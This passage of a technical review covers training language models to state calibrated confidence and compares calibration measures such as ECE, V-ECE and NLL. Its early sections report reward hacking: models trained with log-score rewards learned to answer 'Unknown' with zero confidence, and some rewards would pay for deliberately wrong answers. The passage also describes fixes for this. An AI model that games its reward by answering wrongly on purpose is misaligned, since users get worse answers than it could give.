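| Correctness, log score | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness, log score × 0.19 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The log reward cut accuracy by about two thirds on the easy questions and by nine tenths on the hard ones, where the model's best answer was more likely to fall below the threshold. Late in training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Scaling the log score down prevented this, and Tan and colleagues also suggest clipping the confidence.

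On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the log score and the double Brier penalty both reduced accuracy to almost zero. On an easier mathematics dataset, the log reward reduced it by at most six percentage points. The theory shows when the shortcut increases reward, but whether a model learns it also depends on the data and probably on the size of the model. A sound incentive does not guarantee good results. Training with the reward of $c$ or $c + \ln(1-c)$ gave only 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

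### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score without any reward for correctness. If the model could choose its answers freely, its best policy would be to give answers that were certain to be wrong and state no confidence in them. The method prevents this by generating the answer first and then training only the tokens that state the confidence. The event being predicted, whether the answer is correct, is therefore fixed, as it is in ordinary training.

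They clip confidences at 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties. Clipping alone would not remove the shortcut, because a surely wrong answer stated with 0 confidence would still earn about −0.001, more than any answer in real doubt. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so 9 counts as 0.9 and 10, after clipping, as 0.999. Stating 10 therefore earns a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if the answer is more than 97.8% likely to be right.

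The table compares the main results of the two methods. The mathematics results are averages over three datasets.

| Model and test questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
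| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | none | 63.1% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Both methods improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. RLCR's AUC on HotpotQA was above 0.50, so its low ECE there does not come from stating the same confidence every time. But its confidences carry only modest information about which answers are right, since its Brier score was 0.21 and always stating 0.621 would give 0.235. On mathematics, a separate network trained to predict whether the answers were right matched RLCR's ECE and had a better AUC, at 0.78.

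The gains partly carried over to new kinds of question. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone. Training with Rewarding Doubt lowered ECE from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On questions about everyday knowledge, ECE stayed at about 0.29, but AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Damani and colleagues also took a model already trained for correctness and used the Brier penalty to train only its stated confidence and the analysis before it. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUC was only 0.53. Keeping the answers fixed protects accuracy, but it does not ensure that the confidences distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

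### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation, which can make a proper score reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. Under the log score, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.12 higher if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't, so 0.8 scores higher on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equally large. Because the event happens four times out of five, 0.9 then gets the higher reward on average.

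*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) measured the effect by rewarding a model with the log-likelihood of yes-or-no outcomes. On artificial data, the ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it, while accuracy was 75% either way. On data from a gene-editing experiment, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues leave the division out, as does *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which warns that the division can amplify small differences in a Brier reward.

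### Rewards that use a group of answers

Several follow-ups from 2026 use more than one answer to calculate the reward, though none of those below uses the ECE itself. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which combines the share of correct answers in the group with the correctness of the answer itself.

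The absolute error is not a proper score. If 70% of the group is right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell which answers are right then does best by stating 0.85 instead of 0.70. Ma and colleagues support their method with a theorem that assumes a strictly proper score, so the theorem does not cover this reward. The method still worked well on five mathematics benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 0.139 and 56.5% for RLCR.

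Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's lower accuracy to a conflict between the two goals. If an overconfident model is more often right when it is more confident, a training step that lowers its confidence can also make right answers less likely. But RLCR may not always lower accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used the same base model, Qwen3-8B, and the same collection of training problems. In their results, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics was 65.3%, compared with 64.7% for the method of Ma and colleagues and 64.2% for training on correctness alone.

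*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats agreement among the answers in a group as the model's confidence and uses the log score to penalise the difference between that confidence and correctness. On its own, this reward would heavily penalise the only correct answer in a group, because no other answer agrees with it. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) builds on methods for optimising the AUC, which can be high even if the confidences are miscalibrated.

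*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) scores single answers but uses only whether the confidence is above a threshold. It adds $\beta$ for confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones, subtracts $\beta$ otherwise, and adds one point for any right answer. Ignoring a further term based on past accuracy, an unconfident answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $\beta + p(1 - 2\beta)$, so the method discourages deliberate mistakes only if $\beta$ is below one half. All confidences on the same side of the threshold earn the same reward, so the model isn't trained to distinguish 0.6 from 0.9 when both are on the same side. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this method had an ECE of 0.28 on mathematics, about twice that of RLCR.

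### Confidences the model never tries

Reinforcement learning does not need the derivative of the reward, but it learns only from the responses that the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues found that three base models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that high confidences were common even for wrong answers. They show that the training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward, the derivative of $J$ with respect to that value's logit is

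$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A confidence value that the model states once in a thousand responses therefore gets a very weak training signal, even if it would receive a much higher reward than the values the model usually states.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUC did not improve. The model shifted its stated confidence between a few familiar values to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

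Their remedy is ordinary training on the log-likelihood before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness. They then balance the examples so that every confidence value appears equally often. They train the model on the new confidences for all the responses, but on the reasoning only for the correct ones. With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, while its AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. On eight sets of more general questions, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18.

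## Measuring calibration with the log-likelihood, and which numbers to report

The same NLL can come from an overconfident forecaster with good information or a perfectly calibrated one with worse information. In the town with the barometer, the forecaster who says 0.99 or 0.01 has an NLL of 0.47. So does a forecaster with a weaker instrument who says 0.82 or 0.18 and is right 82% of the time. Recalibrating both forecasters distinguishes them, because it lowers the first NLL to 0.325 but doesn't lower the second.

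### Calibration error as excess loss

Recall that the calibration term is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the NLL. If $f$ is the model's output and $g$ can be any function of it,

$$\text{calibration term} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{NLL of } f\big] - \min_g\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{NLL of } g(f)\big]$$

The same identity holds for the Brier score. Nobody knows the best $g$ for a real model, but one can fit a recalibrator and measure how much it lowers the loss. In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues divide the labelled test set into five parts and fit the recalibrator on four. On the fifth, they subtract the average loss of the recalibrated predictions from that of the original predictions. They repeat this until each part has been used once for scoring, then average the five differences.

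The expected value of this estimate is never above the true calibration term. Because the recalibrator is scored on labels that were not used to fit it, its expected loss on them equals its population loss, which cannot be lower than that of the best recalibrator. The expected estimate is too low by the amount of miscalibration that remains after recalibration. For example, suppose the recalibrator changes the 0.99/0.01 forecasts to 0.85/0.15, when the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. The expected estimate is then 0.134 instead of 0.144.

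A single estimate can still be too high by chance, and a poor recalibrator can make it negative. Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. This always brings the estimate closer to the true calibration error, but it slightly weakens the guarantee when that error is as small as the sampling noise.

They prove that no estimator of the absolute calibration error is unbiased at every true frequency. If a model always predicts 0.5 for an event with probability $\theta$, its error is $|\theta - 0.5|$. The expected value of any estimator computed from $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$, but $|\theta - 0.5|$ has a corner at 0.5, so no polynomial can equal it for every $\theta$.

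### Extending the estimate to the absolute gap

The ECE estimates the absolute gap, whereas the NLL gives a KL divergence and the Brier score gives a squared distance. Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper score gives the absolute gap. A smooth proper score such as the Brier score penalises a misstatement of 0.02 about four times as much as one of 0.01, while the absolute gap penalises it twice as much.

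Their solution is to use a different proper score for each prediction. With two classes, the resulting estimate is simple. Let $f_i$ be the predicted probability of the positive class and $y_i$ the outcome, 0 or 1. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the recalibrator raises the prediction and $-1$ if it lowers it. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(y_i - f_i)$$

Only the direction in which the recalibrator moves a prediction matters. When a forecaster says 0.99 and it rains 90% of the time, $y_i - f_i$ averages −0.09. Any recalibrator that lowers the 0.99, whether to 0.9 or to 0.5, flips the sign and gives the correct gap of 0.09. A recalibrator is most likely to move a prediction the wrong way where the gap is small, so the mistake adds little error.

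The two-class ECE has the same form. It gives all the predictions in a bin the same sign, chosen using their labels so that the bin's contribution is positive. Chance imbalances in a calibrated model therefore always add to the ECE. V-ECE takes its signs from other data, so a chance imbalance is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

The signs also split the total miscalibration into overconfidence, which comes from the predictions that the recalibrator makes less confident, and underconfidence, which comes from the rest.

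V-ECE's default recalibrator starts with temperature scaling. It then corrects the remaining miscalibration with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. This takes about two seconds per thousand predictions on a laptop.

### How well the estimate works

Testing an estimator of calibration error requires models whose true calibration error is known. Berta and colleagues started with 344 classifiers of tabular data, eight for each of 22 two-class and 21 multi-class datasets. For each classifier, they trained a second model to predict the label from the classifier's output. They treated the second model's probabilities as the true frequencies and drew new labels from them.

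The table gives results for the absolute calibration error. The first column of numbers is the sum of the estimation errors as a share of the sum of the true values. The kernel method estimates the frequency at each prediction from nearby predictions, without bins.

| Classes | Estimator | Relative error | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | V-ECE | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
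| Two | ECE, equally filled bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| Two | ECE, equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Two | Kernel method | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |
| More than two | V-ECE | 26% | 0.70 | 2% |
| More than two | Kernel method | 111% | 2.31 | 98% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as a median ratio of 0.72 for V-ECE on the multi-class datasets. For the squared error with two classes, the main text also reports that V-ECE was significantly more accurate than a bias-corrected ECE, but the appendix reports no significant difference.

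With two classes, a recalibrator with only three parameters did as well as the boosted trees and took milliseconds, but the trees were clearly better with more classes. For the squared error, V-ECE typically recovered only about half of the true value with two classes and a third with more, because for this loss the recalibrator has to get the size of each correction right as well as its direction. The benchmark did not include the NLL's calibration term, but estimating that term also requires getting the size right, so estimates of it are probably also well below the true value when the miscalibration is slight.

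An estimator that measures calibration error more accurately can be worse at ranking models by it. An overestimate shared by all the models does not change their order. Among the eight two-class models for each dataset, the equal-width ECE had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the true order, and V-ECE had 0.66. On the multi-class datasets, V-ECE ranked the models better than the kernel method, with a rank correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.73.

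The benchmark contains no image or language models. Its two-class models were mostly well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and errors that small are the hardest to estimate.

### Whether to report calibration at all

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that calibration metrics should not be used to judge the quality of a model's probabilities. Since a proper score averages the loss from decisions over many thresholds, they consider the model with the lower expected score better, whether its remaining loss comes from miscalibration or from lack of information. Reporting accuracy and ECE side by side gives readers no way to choose between two models when one has higher accuracy and the other has lower ECE.

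One example compares two networks on CIFAR-10. After recalibration, a small ResNet-20 had an ECE of 0.8% and an NLL of 0.23. A larger RepVGG network without recalibration had a higher ECE, 3.2%, but a better NLL, 0.21, so choosing the network with the lower ECE would have meant choosing the one whose probabilities were worse as measured by NLL.

Ferrer and Ramos would keep calibration metrics as a diagnostic for developers, who can usually fix miscalibration easily. They use the excess loss, which they call the calibration loss, with a recalibrator that fits one temperature and an offset for each class. The calibration loss measures what a developer would gain by adding that particular recalibrator, so, unlike V-ECE, it need not be close to the true calibration error.

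By this standard, the ECE can be a very misleading measure of how serious a problem is. A system that decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker had an ECE of 8.6%, and recalibration removed 99.6% of its NLL. GPT-2, an early language model, had an ECE of 34.8% when it classified texts as positive or negative, but recalibration removed only 62% of its NLL. The offsets also raised GPT-2's accuracy from about 50% to 89%, presumably because it had predicted the same label nearly every time.

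The calibration loss can also understate miscalibration, because it measures only what the recalibrator can correct. For a RepVGG network on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 5.6%, but recalibration removed only 0.8% of the NLL. Ferrer and Ramos interpreted this as a sign of good calibration, but acknowledged that the recalibrator might have been too simple. An overly simple recalibrator seems more likely, because the ECE was still 5.0% after recalibration, which is too much to be sampling noise on 10,000 images.

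Nixon and colleagues want a separate number that measures only calibration, because networks trained on a proper score often turn out miscalibrated. The excess loss does this without bins. Their experiments also show that the measured improvement can depend heavily on the choice of calibration measure. On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered the usual ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%, but lowered a version that checks each class separately only from 22.4% to 18.1%. A doctor who needs to know the probability of the second or third most likely disease would care about the class-wise figure.

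Some uses of probabilities depend on calibration more than on the overall score. Suppose a forecaster in the town with the barometer says 0.95 on low-pressure days and 0.30 on the others. The NLL is 0.39, much better than the 0.69 of someone who always says 0.5. But a water company that adds up the probabilities to predict the number of wet days in the next thousand would get 625 from this forecaster and the correct number, 500, from the constant one. Ferrer and Ramos's argument is convincing for decisions about individual cases but weaker for totals like this.

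Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score together with the calibration error from that score's decomposition. They prove that among the versions of ECE that raise the gap to a whole-number power, only the squared one is part of a proper score. The absolute gap therefore has no matching score. V-ECE does not supply one, because its special loss is zero for every original prediction and so cannot rank models. When there are too many classes to estimate the full calibration error, one can report the matching top-label error, which never exceeds the full error.

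For the vision transformer on ImageNet, the two reported numbers would be an NLL of 0.65 and a calibration error of at least about 0.085, the amount that temperature scaling removed. Mean replacement would have almost no top-label calibration error, but its NLL would be much worse, at 1.45.

A matched pair also makes improvements easier to measure. Because temperature scaling affects only the calibration term, the fall in the expected score measures the gain in calibration. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) used this to estimate how much recalibration helps. The square root of the Brier score gave stable estimates for test sets of all sizes, while the common calibration estimators did not. Chance inflates the ECE of a well-calibrated model more than that of a badly calibrated one, so on a small test set the ECE understates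 how much a successful recalibration helped.

Gruber and Buettner also prove that, with ten classes, a model can have zero top-label and class-wise calibration error and still be far from fully calibrated. The root-mean-square distance between its forecasts and the true class frequencies can be 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41.

### Weaknesses of the NLL as a headline number

The NLL is infinite if even one true label has a predicted probability of zero, as happened with the vision transformer after histogram binning and isotonic regression. Replacing the zeros with a small number makes the NLL finite, but the result then depends on that number. If 10 of 10,000 true labels have a probability of zero, replacing the zeros with $10^{-7}$ adds 0.016 to the NLL, and replacing them with $10^{-15}$ adds 0.035. Berta and colleagues avoid this arbitrary choice by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution.

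Even without zeros, the lack of an upper limit can make the NLL a noisy measure. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, give an extreme case. They consider services that hide a model's probabilities but allow one question per case: is the probability above a chosen threshold? By choosing the thresholds at random and weighting the answers, they can estimate either score without bias. The weighting adds variance. For the Brier score, the added variance per case is never more than 1/3. For the NLL, if the thresholds are uniformly random and the true label has probability $p$, it is

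$$\frac{1}{p} - 1 - (\ln p)^2$$

which is 78 at $p = 0.01$ and 951 at $p = 0.001$. A few confident mistakes can therefore swamp the estimate. If the model is calibrated, such mistakes are rare enough that the average added variance is at most 1.

Wrong labels in the test set cause a similar problem. Suppose two classifiers always choose the correct one of two classes, one with a confidence of 0.999 and the other with 0.99. On clean labels their NLLs are 0.001 and 0.010. If 1% of the recorded labels are wrong, the NLLs become 0.070 and 0.056, so the better classifier looks clearly worse. The Brier score also reverses the order, but the two values differ by less than 1%. Both scores are working as intended, because 0.99 is the correct probability that the recorded label matches the classifier's choice. But most readers want to know how well a model predicts the true labels.

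The NLL also has no natural scale. Always stating the base rates gives an NLL of 6.91 on ImageNet and 0.69 for a coin-like event, so a value of 0.65 is good on ImageNet but poor for the coin-like event. Ferrer and Ramos therefore divide the NLL by the NLL of a forecaster who always states the base rates. On this normalised scale, the vision transformer scores 0.09 and the overconfident forecaster with the barometer scores 0.68. Until it is recalibrated, a model with a value above 1 gives worse probabilities than the base rates. The speaker-recognition system scored 1.97 before recalibration and 0.008 afterwards.

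Normalising does not prevent infinite losses. The Brier score avoids them, but it hardly distinguishes 0.99 from 0.9999. Ferrer and Ramos therefore consider it a poor choice for high-stakes uses and recommend the NLL unless the application calls for something else. If the costs of the possible mistakes are known, they would report the average cost of the resulting decisions.

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) raises a different objection, about what people infer from the number. It gives simple examples in which the model with the higher log-likelihood on test data makes less accurate point forecasts. Suppose two models predict temperatures, each giving a bell-shaped distribution. The first has a typical error of 1 degree but predicts a standard deviation of 0.3. The second has a typical error of 2 degrees and correctly predicts a standard deviation of 2. For a continuous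 quantity, the NLL uses the probability density at the observed value. It is 5.27 for the first model and 2.11 for the second, although the first model's forecasts are twice as accurate. If the first model had predicted the correct standard deviation of 1, its NLL would have been 1.42.

The paper's other examples concern Bayesian inference, which computes a distribution over a model's parameters, the posterior, from data. Exact computation is often too slow, so researchers use approximations and commonly compare them by test log-likelihood. But the approximation with the higher log-likelihood can be further from the true posterior. Suppose a model assumes noise of 1 degree when the real noise is 2. With plenty of data, the exact posterior leaves little uncertainty about the parameters, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of about 1 and an NLL of 2.92. An approximation that greatly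 overstates the parameter uncertainty could widen the forecasts to 2 degrees and lower the NLL to 2.11, but only because that error offsets the model's underestimate of the noise.

In each of these examples, the model with the higher log-likelihood did give the better forecast distribution. The examples therefore count only against using the log-likelihood as a substitute for some other quantity that one could measure directly.

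Another reply to the NLL's critics is to report the NLL after recalibration, as in the calibrated log-likelihood. The ranking of models then doesn't depend on a temperature error that is easy to correct, and in the temperature example the more accurate model would rank first. However, the score applies to the recalibrated model, which users have only if they also receive the recalibrator.

### Two models compared

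Ferrer and Ramos give enough results for two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-20 and VGG19, to compare them on all these measures. The accuracies and NLLs below are converted from the paper's normalised values. The last row assumes that a mistake costs 1 and passing an image to a person costs 0.1.

| Question | Measure | ResNet-20 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the predicted class right? | Accuracy | 92.6% | 93.9% |
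| How good are the probabilities as they stand? | NLL | 0.281 | 0.352 |
| How do they compare with stating the base rates? | Normalised NLL | 0.122 | 0.153 |
| How much would recalibration gain? | Calibration loss | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| How good are the probabilities after recalibration? | Recalibrated NLL | 0.233 | 0.237 |
| How far is confidence from accuracy? | ECE | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| What do decisions cost if a person can take over? | Cost per image | 0.041 | 0.049 |

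VGG19 is the better choice for someone who needs only a label for each image. ResNet-20 is less accurate but much less overconfident, so it is better for someone who uses the probabilities and cannot change the model. For a developer who can recalibrate, the two are nearly equal, with NLLs of 0.233 and 0.237 and costs per image of 0.031 and 0.032. ResNet-20 has the lower ECE, 3.9% against 5.0%, but these figures don't show that recalibration would remove a third of VGG19's NLL and a sixth of ResNet-20's. If mistakes on one particular class cost ten times as much as the others, and no person can take over from the model, VGG19 has the lower cost both before and after recalibration.
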